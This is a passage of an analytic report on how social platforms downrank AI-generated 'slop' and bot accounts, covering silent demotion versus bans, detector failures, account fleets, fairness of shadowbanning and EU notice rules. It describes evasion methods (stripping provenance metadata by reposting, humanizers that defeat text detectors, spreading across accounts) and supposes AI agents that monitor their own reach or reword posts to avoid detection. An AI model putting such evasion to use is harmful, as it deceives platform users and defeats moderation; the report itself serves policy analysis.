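The two explanations may be connected. Fifty fake votes are enough to lift a story above others that have 40 genuine votes each, but they hardly matter where popular stories get 4,000. This makes a new platform much easier to manipulate than Reddit or X, so Digg's experience is weak evidence about what bots can do to a large platform. It does suggest that banning accounts is not enough if operators can replace them quickly.

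### Silence or removal

The main argument for silently downranking a bot is that its operator may keep using it. If a platform bans an account, the operator finds out at the next login and opens another. Suppose a platform detects each bot after five days and a new account costs $1. With bans, the operator replaces the account every five days, pays about $6 a month and always has a working bot. If the platform instead hides the account from everyone, and the operator takes ten days to notice, the bot reaches people on only five days in every fifteen. The operator also pays less, about $2 a month, because they replace accounts less often.

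The benefit of downranking an account without telling its operator depends almost entirely on how long the operator takes to notice. An operator who checks every day loses only one day in six. Checking is easy, since Le Merrer and colleagues tested millions of Twitter accounts from outside the platform, and software can use a second account to look for its own replies as soon as it posts them. Silent downranking should therefore work best against careless operators running crude bots. An autonomous agent instructed to monitor its own results could notice a hidden reply within minutes.

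Downranking also has to cut off nearly all of an account's audience to have this effect, and most platforms' rules for AI content don't go that far. If a persona with 20,000 followers gets half its views from strangers, excluding it from recommendations removes only that half. It can still reply, send messages and build up a history that makes it look like a real person. Truong, Lou and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this, since its fake accounts did most of their damage by getting people to follow them.

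A ban removes an account's followers and history, which is a heavy loss for a persona built over six months but almost nothing for an account opened yesterday. Platforms therefore have more to gain from banning established personas and silently hiding new accounts, which operators can replace for a dollar.

The accounts most worth banning are also the ones where a mistake does the most harm. In the comments on Slashdot's report about X's code, one user complained that X had permanently suspended their 15-year-old account for "inauthentic behavior" and instantly rejected every appeal. We can't tell from the comment whether X was wrong, but someone who really had used an account for 15 years would lose far more from a ban than from a month of lower reach.

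Identity checks let a platform act against an established account without guessing. It can demote the account while it asks the owner for proof of identity, then restore or close it depending on the response. LinkedIn has been expanding its verification of profiles and company pages alongside its measures against slop. Checks also make large groups of personas harder to build, because an operator who wants 500 verified accounts needs 500 people willing to lend their identities.

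An identity check can't establish who writes an account's posts, because a real person can pass it and then hand the account to an agent. Checks also exclude some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An agent that openly identifies itself as software has no identity document to show, but a platform could ask which person or company is responsible for it and limit how many unsolicited replies it may post.

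The evidence on warnings is no more conclusive. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' Facebook study, deleting comments with a warning changed how people behaved and silently hiding them didn't, but those people were writing their own comments. A simple spam program doesn't respond to a warning unless its operator changes it. An agent built on a language model could read the warning and, depending on its instructions, might stop posting, or reword its posts to avoid detection.

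A platform could compare silent demotion, bans and identity checks by grouping suspected bots by operator, using signals such as shared devices or payment details, and randomly assigning each group to one of the three. Assigning single accounts wouldn't work, because an operator whose bots got different treatment could compare them. Over the next three months, the platform would count how many new accounts each operator opened and how many people those accounts reached through posts, replies or messages. The test would miss operators who hide the links between their accounts well, and those operators may respond most skilfully to enforcement.

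## How do producers get around downranking?

Producers can stop a platform from recognising their material, spread it over more accounts than the platform can track, fake the engagement that raises a post's ranking, or reach people outside the feed. Researchers have measured the first method best, because they can test detectors without a platform's help. Detectors often fail even when nobody is trying to evade them, since ordinary uploading and reposting remove many of the traces they rely on.

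### Marks that don't survive the upload

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video app Sora, checked that it carried C2PA metadata, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to see.

The first platform to receive a clip could use its metadata for ranking before discarding it. But anyone who downloads the clip from there and posts it elsewhere shares a file with no record of its origin. Producers can also choose a generator whose marks a platform doesn't read. IPTC noted that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't read the marks on Meta AI's images.

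Watermarks last longer because they are embedded in the image itself. Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID by late 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). A survey of AI security, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), lists SynthID's robustness to common edits at over 99%. Text watermarks do worse. The survey rates one well-known method as fragile to paraphrasing and describes SynthID's text version as needing long passages.

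Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out. People can also forge watermarks, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns, so a platform that downranks everything with a watermark could penalise real footage.

### Compression and rewording

When an item carries no mark, the platform has to judge the item itself. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited. They first compressed the videos to simulate what social platforms do to reposted clips. When each detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

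Their repeated-compression test explains part of the failure. WaveRep, one of the leading detectors, started with an AUC of 0.93, meaning it scored a random fake video above a random real one 93% of the time. Within five rounds of compression, its AUC fell to nearly 0.5, which is about chance, so changing the threshold would not fix it.

This test was harder on detectors than most slop would be. Sixty percent of the videos had been compressed at least five times, while a producer who uploads a new clip directly gives the platform a much cleaner file. The detectors were also public research models, and a platform could train a better one on its own uploads. But the result suggests that detection gets much worse once a video has been passed between apps.

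*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to detect fake crisis footage caught 46.0% of it on average before simulated social sharing and 1.4% after. For still images, *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that some specialised detectors recognised fewer than 1% of fakes after the images had been shared on social media, though a general-purpose vision model with a simple classifier was still right about 72% of the time.

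Reposting text doesn't change its wording, so producers who want to evade detection have to reword it. Commercial services called humanizers do this automatically. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers in three ways, then ran the results through a humanizer. Before humanizing, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught over 80% and around 60% of the AI versions, respectively. After humanizing, each caught less than 4%.

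Detection can still work after AI text is reworded. *SlopShape* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies AI-written commercial web posts by their structure instead of their wording. It missed 9 of 1,450 AI posts before rewording and 18 after. The rewording in that test may have been gentler than a humanizer's, and commercial web posts tend to follow a template. Structure should still be harder to disguise than vocabulary, because changing it means rewriting the post.

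| Material | Change | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent academic abstracts, Pangram (Karr and colleagues) | Humanizer | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| Recent academic abstracts, GPTZero (Karr and colleagues) | Humanizer | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Crisis videos (Liang and colleagues) | Simulated social sharing | 46.0% | 1.4% |
| Commercial web posts (*SlopShape*) | Rewording | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The newest general models are also good detectors when nobody has disguised the text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon and a newer version of Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, with at most one false alarm among 9,687 human ones. (One member of the team works at Pangram.) GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so a platform with a million posts a day would pay roughly $27,000 a day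 at list prices, or probably less because social posts are short. How well these models detect humanized text matters more for downranking, because a producer facing a penalty has a reason to use a humanizer.

Ordinary users also change their wording to avoid moderation. "Algospeak" means altering or replacing words that a platform's software might flag, and *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats it as a trade-off between escaping detection and being understood. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that people who post videos promoting eating disorders misspell banned terms, then switch to images and sounds that insiders recognise when platforms ban the misspellings. Each of these changes makes the message harder for newcomers to follow.

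Producers of AI text may be able to evade detectors better without losing more of the original facts. *Humanized but Still True* (2026) compared humanizers and found no reliable trade-off between evading detectors and preserving facts.

### Moving out of the "wholly AI" category

Snapchat's and Deezer's exclusions cover only material made entirely by AI, so a producer can avoid either rule by adding some human-made material. This isn't always evasion, since the platform may well want to recommend a video if someone filmed half of it themselves.

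*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted political videos made from real influencers' clips. The network redrew the influencers' lips and added AI voices reading new scripts, many of them about the trade war between the United States and Canada. It used one clip of a finance creator in six reels, each with a different script. TikTok's AI label appeared on 4% of the videos that used real creators' footage. Because most of each picture is real, a rule against wholly synthetic video might not cover these videos, although they are far more deceptive than an AI-generated video of a kitten.

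Human editing also makes AI text harder to find, but by less than humanizers do. *LLMTrace* (2025) tested how accurately software can locate AI-written passages in documents that mix human and AI text. The software scored 0.66–0.73 out of 1 when people had edited the text and 0.79–0.86 for other mixtures.

Testing for who had the ideas in a text may work better than testing for who worded it. In a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of a text's ideas 97% of the time, and 99% of the time when a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose. This kind of test fits LinkedIn's rule well, because the rule is meant to spare members who use a chatbot to tidy up their own stories. Detectors that look only at wording often flag such writing. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that AI had only refined,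 so people who openly used AI to polish their work were much more likely to be flagged than people who hid its use with a humanizer.

### Spreading over many accounts

Demoting or closing an account matters less to a producer who has others. Steel's network had at least 293 accounts. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, it grew from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 posting 108 a day, and the videos drew 22.1 million plays. All the accounts were still active on 11 November. The same research centre had found 20 YouTube channels promoting Albertan secession in April, and in June it found 340 Facebook pages earning money from AI-generated fake news.

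When platforms act against accounts, replacements tend to appear. Indicator reported 88 TikTok accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists, and TikTok removed many of the reported accounts and videos. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* then described another group of accounts with a combined 5.5 million followers. Different people may have run the two groups, since a profitable format attracts imitators.

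Stanusch and colleagues found clearer cases of a single operator coming back. One TikTok account that posted false news had 85 million views by mid-September 2025 and became inaccessible only in October, probably because TikTok removed it. Its operator had two other accounts. Another account vanished and seemed to return under a new name with its videos uploaded again. Some operators may also have bought older accounts, which come with followers and a clean record, but the researchers couldn't tell how many.

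Companies now sell fleets of AI accounts. Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, charged $1,500 to $7,500 a month to create and run them, with people doing some "touch-up" work, according to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025). Someone hacked the company, took control of more than 1,000 smartphones and found at least hundreds of AI accounts promoting products, often without saying that the posts were adverts (404 Media's *Hack reveals the a16z-backed phone farm flooding TikTok with AI influencers*). Running accounts on real phones makes it harder for a platform to notice that one company controls them all. The hack shows that the fleet existed, but not how well its posts did.

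Some operators don't need a supplier. Groups in China, Iran and Israel used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a New York Times investigation. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of such campaigns but says it is unclear whether they change public opinion.

Fleets of accounts leave patterns. Steel traced the network through shared formats, captions and typos. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* examined the accounts behind 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US election and identified coordinated ones by their synchronised posting, repeated speech and reused footage. These methods work best when operators make little effort to vary their posts, and language models make it easy to vary the scripts.

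### Posting more

If an extra post costs almost nothing, a producer can make up for a 90% cut in reach by posting ten times as much. Suppose a video normally gets 1,000 views, every 1,000 views earn $1, and each video costs one cent to make:

| Situation | Videos a day | Views a day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 10,000 | $9.90 |
| 90% cut, same output | 10 | 1,000 | $0.90 |
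| 90% cut, ten times the output | 100 | 10,000 | $9.00 |
| As above, with a limit of 10 videos per account; accounts cost $1 and last five days | 100 | 10,000 | $7.00 |
| As above, but accounts cost $20 | 100 | 10,000 | −$31.00 |
| 90% cut, ten times the output, no limit per account, no payment for views | 100 | 10,000 | −$1.00 |

Downranking costs this producer 90 cents a day, and users see as much slop as before. A person whose two-hour videos the platform misclassifies can't make up the loss by posting more. A limit on posts per account only works if accounts are expensive, for instance because each one needs an identity check.

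The example assumes that the hundredth video does as well as the first, which is probably too optimistic. Across the accounts Stanusch and colleagues studied, the correlation between posting and views was only 0.20, so differences in posting explained about 4% of the variation in views. But a comparison between different accounts doesn't show what one producer would gain by posting more. Some accounts got most of their views from a few viral videos, so each of their posts is more like a small chance of a large audience.

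Per-account posting limits would also miss most of the accounts researchers have found. Only 11 of the 354 accounts posted more than 100 videos in the month, or a little over three a day. Steel's network averaged less than one video per account per day at its peak. A limit would have to apply to all of an operator's accounts together, which again requires the platform to link them.

Payment limits work only on producers whom the platform pays. In Stanusch and colleagues' sample, 129 accounts had enough followers for TikTok's creator payments, but only 13% of their posts met the other requirements. Many operators sought other income by advertising supplements, selling courses or promoting the AI tools they used. Steel's network had no visible source of income. Euronews reported in *Banned but still paid* (2026) that some disinformation accounts on Facebook kept earning money after they were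 banned.

### Faking popularity

Producers can buy or automate engagement to try to raise their ranking scores directly. There is little evidence of how often this works, because only the platform can see which likes it counted. Stanusch and colleagues saw 19 AI accounts each lose more than 100 followers in a month, and suggest that TikTok may have been removing fake followers.

Bot accounts can also promote posts written by real people. In August 2026 X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centres and amplifying posts by real US citizens (TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). Demoting the citizens' posts would punish people who had done nothing wrong, and X can discount the bots' engagement only after identifying them.

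### Leaving the feed

Content excluded from recommendations can still reach users in other ways, such as through search. In its 2025 test of TikTok and Instagram hashtags, AI Forensics identified 153 accounts in search results that specialised in automated AI content.

Producers can also move people to a group chat, a direct link or another service. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes X accounts that use personalised replies and voice notes to promote pages on the subscription site OnlyFans. X's ranking doesn't affect what subscribers see on those pages.

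Downranking still limits recruitment. Suppose a persona gets 10,000 views a day and 1% of viewers join its group chat. After a month, the chat has 3,000 members. If downranking then cuts the persona's views by 90%, new members fall from 100 a day to 10, but the 3,000 stay. As with cascades, an early penalty achieves far more than a late one. Outsiders can't easily check how much of this recruitment happens, because private chats have no public view counts.

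### Do secret rules help?

Platforms argue that publishing their rules helps people evade them, and X withheld its instructions to spam classifiers for this reason. The argument is strongest for details like these, because anyone who had the instructions could run their own similar model and reword a post until it passed, without risking an account. Watermarks also depend on secrets, since an attacker with full access to the system can defeat any of them, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*.

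Secrecy does much less to protect the rules themselves, because large producers can work them out. By the estimate in the section on audits, someone needs about 260 posts to have a good chance of noticing a penalty that halves views. Steel's network posted that many in two and a half days, while a person who posts twice a week would need two and a half years. Stanusch and colleagues describe rapid, repeated testing of the algorithm as part of how AI accounts operate. Secrecy therefore mostly hides the rules from honest users. Someone who wants to know whether Snapchat will accept stock footage with a synthetic voice can only guess, while a large producer can upload twenty versions and see which ones get views.

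How much publishing a downranking rule helps evaders depends on the rule. If LinkedIn announces that it demotes a particular sentence pattern, a slop producer can drop the pattern and change nothing else. If it announces that posts need a specific point of view, many people will comply by writing better posts, but some producers will have a model invent an anecdote, which makes the post less generic but also false.

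The platform could sensibly publish what it penalises and how severely, while keeping thresholds, classifier instructions and watermark keys private. It could publish old instructions after replacing them, so that outsiders could check how it had applied its rules.

Keeping a detector secret prevents other platforms from using it to find AI-generated content in their feeds. When the Post ran its test, OpenAI could detect the invisible marks in Sora videos but kept the tool for internal use.

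## Is it fair to sanction people without telling them?

Downranking without notice is hardest to defend when the platform has made a mistake, because the person affected can't point it out. They may just see fewer likes and decide that their writing has got worse. Defenders reply that a platform never promised anyone an audience. If they are right, most other complaints about downranking are much weaker.

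### Does anyone have a right to reach?

The usual slogan is that freedom of speech is not freedom of reach, and part of this is hard to dispute. If a user looks at 20 of 500 candidate posts, the other 480 go unseen on that visit, and no ranking system could fit them all in. Gillespie accepts that platforms have to select, and thinks a healthy public sphere may even need them to.

The slogan works best where people can easily find a speaker without the platform's help. On YouTube, recommendations accounted for 70% of watch time by 2016, according to a Wired report that Gillespie quotes. A video that YouTube leaves out of recommendations is still public, but it has lost the main way viewers find videos.

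The effect of downranking depends on the audience a speaker already has. Suppose an established creator gets 100,000 views per video, 60,000 of them from followers, while a newcomer gets 1,000 views, 20 of them from followers. If a platform excludes both from recommendations, the established creator keeps 60% of their views, while the newcomer keeps only 2%, which is close to removal.

People with no right to an audience can still have a right to fair treatment. No applicant has a right to a particular job, but an applicant can fairly complain if a faulty test marks them as a fraud and the employer rejects them without saying why. An author whose post ranks lower because viewers prefer other posts is like an applicant who loses to a better candidate, but an author whose reply gets a score of zero because X has classified it as spam is more like the applicant marked as a fraud.

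A platform should give notice when it makes a finding about a post or account and lowers its reach as a result, but not every time a feed passes over a post. The line isn't always clear, because a ranking model can learn to rank a style of writing lower without anyone labeling it. Gillespie also doubts that platforms could be fully transparent about reduction, since a post has no "normal" reach to compare with. But a notice can be useful if it only explains what the platform decided and why, without estimating how many views the author lost.

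### Notice and appeal

In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied eight creators through diaries and interviews. The creators were women, pole dancers, plus-size or LGBTQ+, and some fit several of these descriptions. They lost income and spent unpaid hours trying to work out what had gone wrong, swapping theories with other creators and making changes that didn't solve the problem. Eight people can't show how common this is, and the study relies on their own accounts of being restricted. But the lost time harmed them whether or not each suspicion was right.

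The best argument for secret sanctions is that notice helps the people a platform most wants to stop. Kojah and colleagues accept that secrecy is useful against people who spread harmful material. According to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023), platforms use shadowbans when they expect a user to get around an open ban.

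This argument is weaker against large operators, who can detect a penalty by testing. Reddit's experience also suggests that platforms don't have to keep sanctions completely secret. Since 2011, a bot in the forum r/ShadowBan has replied to anyone who posts there, telling them whether Reddit has shadowbanned them and listing any of their recent posts that Reddit has removed. Spammers can use the bot too, but Reddit continued to shadowban people.

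In December 2022, Instagram began showing users whether their posts or profile were ineligible for recommendation and letting them appeal. Kojah and colleagues object that this mostly renamed shadowbanning, since Instagram still restricted the same kinds of content. They have a point, because notice lets people challenge a decision but doesn't make a bad rule fair. Cost is a weak excuse for not telling users, since EU law already requires platforms to explain such decisions to the people affected, and the filings Sekwenz counted include millions of demotions.

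Downranking can do more total harm than removal, although defenders are right that removal is harsher for a single post. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a creator who gets 1,000 views a day, and restores the account after a three-day appeal. The creator loses about 3,000 views. If the platform instead silently halves the creator's reach for 60 days, the creator loses about 30,000.

### Mistakes

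*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, June 2026) reported complaints from people who run "faceless" channels, where they never appear on camera. They said YouTube's campaign against slop was penalising videos made entirely by people, and that its algorithm now favoured on-camera hosts. YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale.

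The creators' complaints don't prove that YouTube penalised them, since viewers may have lost interest in the format. YouTube could also reasonably rank a video lower because viewers dislike it. But viewers can't see who wrote a script, so a survey about slop may measure how artificial a video seems rather than how it was made.

The best current text detectors make very few mistakes when they label a whole document as AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when almost none should have contained AI text. The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged two pages, while an open model flagged 1,593. At those rates, a platform checking a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 100 with Pangram and 79,000 with the open model. Error rates on social posts could be higher, because the posts are often much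 shorter than web pages.

Mistakes become more common when a platform also acts against text that is partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for the "AI" labels of both Pangram and GPTZero. Counting "mixed" labels as well raised Pangram's rate sharply, and GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. A fair policy would therefore need much stronger evidence to penalise mixed text.

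If LinkedIn accuses a writer of using AI, the writer can at least show earlier drafts. It's much harder to prove that a post isn't generic, so an appeal under LinkedIn's rule against generic posts would probably depend on whether the second reviewer shared the first one's taste.

### Unequal burdens

The concern that detectors treat some groups worse comes largely from a 2023 study of seven detectors. On average, they wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 English essays by Chinese students, but 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes this work, adds that the detectors flagged the Chinese students' own writing much more often than versions whose vocabulary ChatGPT had improved.

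Newer research is more mixed. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The 2023 study had attributed the bias to detectors that treat predictable text as AI-written. Non-native writers use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, but their grammatical errors make it less so, and in Czech the errors had the larger effect. The paper also found that current detectors can work well without relying on predictability. However, the simplest detector tested wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It was trained on news, fiction and non-fiction, so the academic style probably caused the errors.

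Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates ran from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After editing, some detectors were more likely to flag a manuscript as AI-generated and others were less likely. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it shows that the results depended heavily on the choice of detector, but not that any detector is biased against non-native writers.

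*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) found that an AI detector flagged a slightly higher share of Reddit posts from autism forums than from general ones. When every post was cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector dates from 2019, and the study inferred who was autistic from where people posted, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

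| Study | Comparison | Wrongly flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, as reported by Al Ali and colleagues | English essays by Chinese students and by US eighth-graders | 61.3% and 5.1% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, simplest detector | Czech essays by non-native and native writers | 8.7% and 6.2%, possibly chance |
| Park and colleagues, detector LastDE+ | Same manuscripts before and after human editing | 19.9% and 27.3% |
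| Park and colleagues, detector MAGE | Same manuscripts before and after human editing | 16.7% and 7.6% |
| Chambers and Kelley | Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums | 1.9% and 1.5% |

One reply is that every ranking system favours somebody, as newspaper editors did when they decided what to print. Gillespie agrees that traditional media pushed marginalised groups aside, often by calling their work low quality. He adds that downranking could in theory help these groups if platforms used it against people who harass them, though he doubts platforms will.

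Some inequality is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify a test that wrongly accuses one group more often than another. Demoting people without telling them also makes that kind of bias harder to find. If a platform told people when it demoted them, Polish or Nigerian users could compare notices and see a pattern. A platform could also publish its classifier's false positive rate for each language.

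### Guessing at the rules

In a US survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), nearly one in ten social media users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. These users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender, and they most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%). In survey results cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, the most common way people reached this conclusion, after a drop in engagement, was checking from a second account (42%). Checking this way is a much better test than a drop in engagement, although it would miss an ordinary demotion in other people's feeds.

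The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes surveys and interviews with users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Some tested one another's suspicions and shared the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Many who believed a platform had shadowbanned them felt frustrated and thought worse of it.

Beliefs about what a platform downranks can change what people say. Someone who thinks that a platform downranks posts about immigration may stop writing about it, even if no such rule exists. If a platform downranks AI content, writers might avoid ordinary phrases that they fear will sound like a chatbot.

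A platform could reply that it isn't responsible for rumours, and data from Reddit support this up to a point. Suchow and colleagues counted 94,173 posts made over about a decade by people checking whether they were shadowbanned, and 96.6% came from users who weren't. Some of these users had other problems, such as a removed post, and some may have been checking out of curiosity. When the researchers asked 500 users why they had been suspicious, the most common reason, given by 16%, was lower engagement than expected.

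But secrecy helps rumours like these survive. In 2018 there was a row over Republicans missing from Twitter's search suggestions, and in 2020 Black Lives Matter activists accused TikTok of hiding their videos. Both companies blamed technical glitches, according to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, but users could not easily check these explanations.

The University of Michigan researchers recommend that platforms explain why they suppress certain categories and validate users' experiences instead of denying them. Explaining the rules makes sense, but validating every suspicion would often confirm something false. Reddit's bot does better because it gives each person a specific answer, including the many who have not been sanctioned.

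### Platforms that sell the tools they penalise

In December 2026 YouTube stopped paying for AI-generated music, saying that it wanted to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans" (Hutchinson 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). Its parent company, Google, invests heavily in AI elsewhere (Kotzer 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*). Constantin reports a related worry that Google could use viewers' ratings of slop to train its own video models, in which case viewers would be helping Google make AI videos that are harder to recognise.

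A company can sell a tool without promising to promote or pay for everything people make with it. If YouTube withholds payment for AI-generated music, including music made with Google's generators, it is being consistent, even if the two businesses work against each other.

The complaint of unfairness is much stronger when a platform exempts its own tools. Snapchat's broader exception covers videos generated in its app, and X's check for coordinated spam exempts Grok's replies. These exemptions don't match the reasons for the rules, since viewers gain nothing when content comes from one company's generator rather than another's. An exemption for any tool that reliably marks its output would be easier to defend, because competitors could qualify for it.

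### What the public supports

The closest surveys don't cover downranking of AI content directly. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports a 2025 poll of 1,509 US adults in which 71% favoured requiring labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified, and 6% opposed it. Support was probably higher because the question mentioned no drawbacks, such as wrongly labelled posts.

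In Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info*, about 72% of respondents found it acceptable for platforms to remove inaccurate posts about public health. Slightly fewer, about 65%, accepted the milder penalty of making those posts less visible. Support for removing AI slop might be much lower, because a dull AI picture can't hurt people the way false health claims can.

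*Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2025) reports a survey of 1,010 American social media users about ten measures against misinformation. Labelling false posts and notifying the people who had posted them were more popular than removing the posts or showing them less. Perceived fairness predicted support about twice as strongly as perceived effectiveness, though people may call a measure fair because they already like it.

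In their EU filings on synthetic media, platforms report far more removals and demotions than labels, though they may apply many labels without filing a statement.

These surveys suggest that people would accept downranking more readily if platforms notified the users affected. The surveys can't settle whether silent downranking is fair, because most respondents will never be wrongly flagged by a classifier.

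### Bots, agents and people who look like them

Telling people about a sanction lets them correct a mistake, plan around a loss of income or stop breaking a rule. A bot persona has no livelihood to protect, so any claim to notice belongs to its operator. That claim is weak if the operator has deceived readers about who is speaking, especially if they would use the notice to replace the account.

If an agent openly names the person or company behind it, that operator should get the same notice and appeal as any business, since customers may depend on the agent. A platform could offer these rights to anyone who discloses an agent and names someone responsible for it, which would also give operators a reason to disclose.

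The hard cases are accounts that might belong to either a bot or a person. The platform can't give notice only to the people, because it doesn't know which accounts are theirs. Whether withholding notice is justified depends largely on how many of the flagged accounts belong to people.

As a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose a platform silently demotes accounts it suspects of being bots, and a bot's operator takes ten days to notice and open a new account. A wrongly flagged person stays demoted for 60 days without notice, but for only three days with notice and an appeal. Notice therefore spares each wrongly flagged person 57 days of demotion, but it also lets each bot's operator open a new account immediately, instead of after ten days of posting without an audience.

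| People among the 1,000 accounts | Bot-free days lost by giving notice | Days of wrongful demotion avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,800 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 5,700 |
| 150 | 8,500 | 8,550 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 28,500 |

If a day of wrongly suppressing a person matters as much as a day of stopping a bot, telling accounts about the sanction is better than silence once people make up about 15% of the flagged accounts. That threshold falls to about 2% if operators detect the sanction after one day instead of ten, so agents that monitor their own reach weaken the case for silence. The calculation leaves out how many people each bot reaches, and some would give the person's day much more weight. To use the calculation, the platform would have to check a random sample of flagged accounts to find out how many belong to people.

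Appeals are another difficulty, because an agent can write a convincing one in seconds. If an operator appealed on behalf of 1,000 accounts and each appeal took five minutes to review, reviewers would need about 83 hours to answer them. The platform could allow only one appeal per verified person. That would be a small burden for most people, but anonymous users would have to choose between their privacy and their reach.

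## What must platforms tell the people they downrank?

In the EU, a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the author and explain why. US law imposes no such general duty, and the UK lets people complain about some demotions without requiring platforms to disclose them. Even in the EU, platforms can argue that a low ranking isn't a penalty, and authors rarely have the evidence to prove otherwise.

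### The EU's duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict an item's visibility on the grounds that the content is illegal or incompatible with their terms and conditions. The article lists demotion as one such restriction, and Recital 55, part of the law's explanatory preamble, adds shadow banning.

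The platform must give the user the statement by the day the restriction starts. The statement must explain what the platform did (and for how long, where relevant), which facts and which law or contract term the platform relied on, whether software was involved, and how to contest the decision.

The duty applies only if the platform acted because the item was illegal or broke its terms. If a post ranks low because the model predicts that few people will like it, the platform doesn't have to send the author a statement. It can be unclear whether the duty covers rules against AI content. LinkedIn could argue that a generic post breaks no rule and that its feed just ranks other posts higher.

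That argument looks weak for an announced policy. Under the DSA, any clause governing the relationship between platform and user is part of the terms, whatever the platform calls it. Leerssen (2024), *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that Article 14 also requires platforms to describe any restrictions they impose, including on visibility, in their terms. A company that defines a category, trains a classifier to find it and downranks what the classifier flags will struggle to argue that this is ordinary ranking. However, none of the cases below settles the question.

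X's help pages mention notice for only some kinds of downranking. *Our range of enforcement options* promises labels that tell authors and viewers when X has limited a post for violating its rules, and says authors can appeal. A second X page, *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*, lists other reasons for reduced reach, such as experiments, spam detection and a finding that a post is "low quality", but mentions no notice for these. Most AI slop would probably fall under the second page.

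### The exception for floods

Platforms don't owe a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55 describes this as content that someone spreads by intentionally manipulating the service, particularly with bots or fake accounts. On a plain reading, the content must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial all at once, so the exception covers much less AI material than it first seems to:

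| Hypothetical or earlier case | Deceptive | High volume | Commercial | Does the platform owe reasons for a demotion under its terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of AI influencers posting undisclosed adverts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steel's network of political videos, with no visible income | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Probably |
| A channel posting 30 labelled AI kitten videos a day for advertising money | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably |
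| A shop's agent that openly identifies itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One generic post by a LinkedIn member | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

So a covert political campaign seems to have a better claim to notice than a covert advertising campaign, although it could do more harm.

The exception depends on what the content is, not on what the platform suspects. A platform that mistakes a person for a spam bot and silently demotes them under its terms breaches Article 17, even if it acted in good faith. Because the DSA requires a statement for each wrongly flagged person, it rules out the trade-off in the previous section, where silence could be justified if few enough of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

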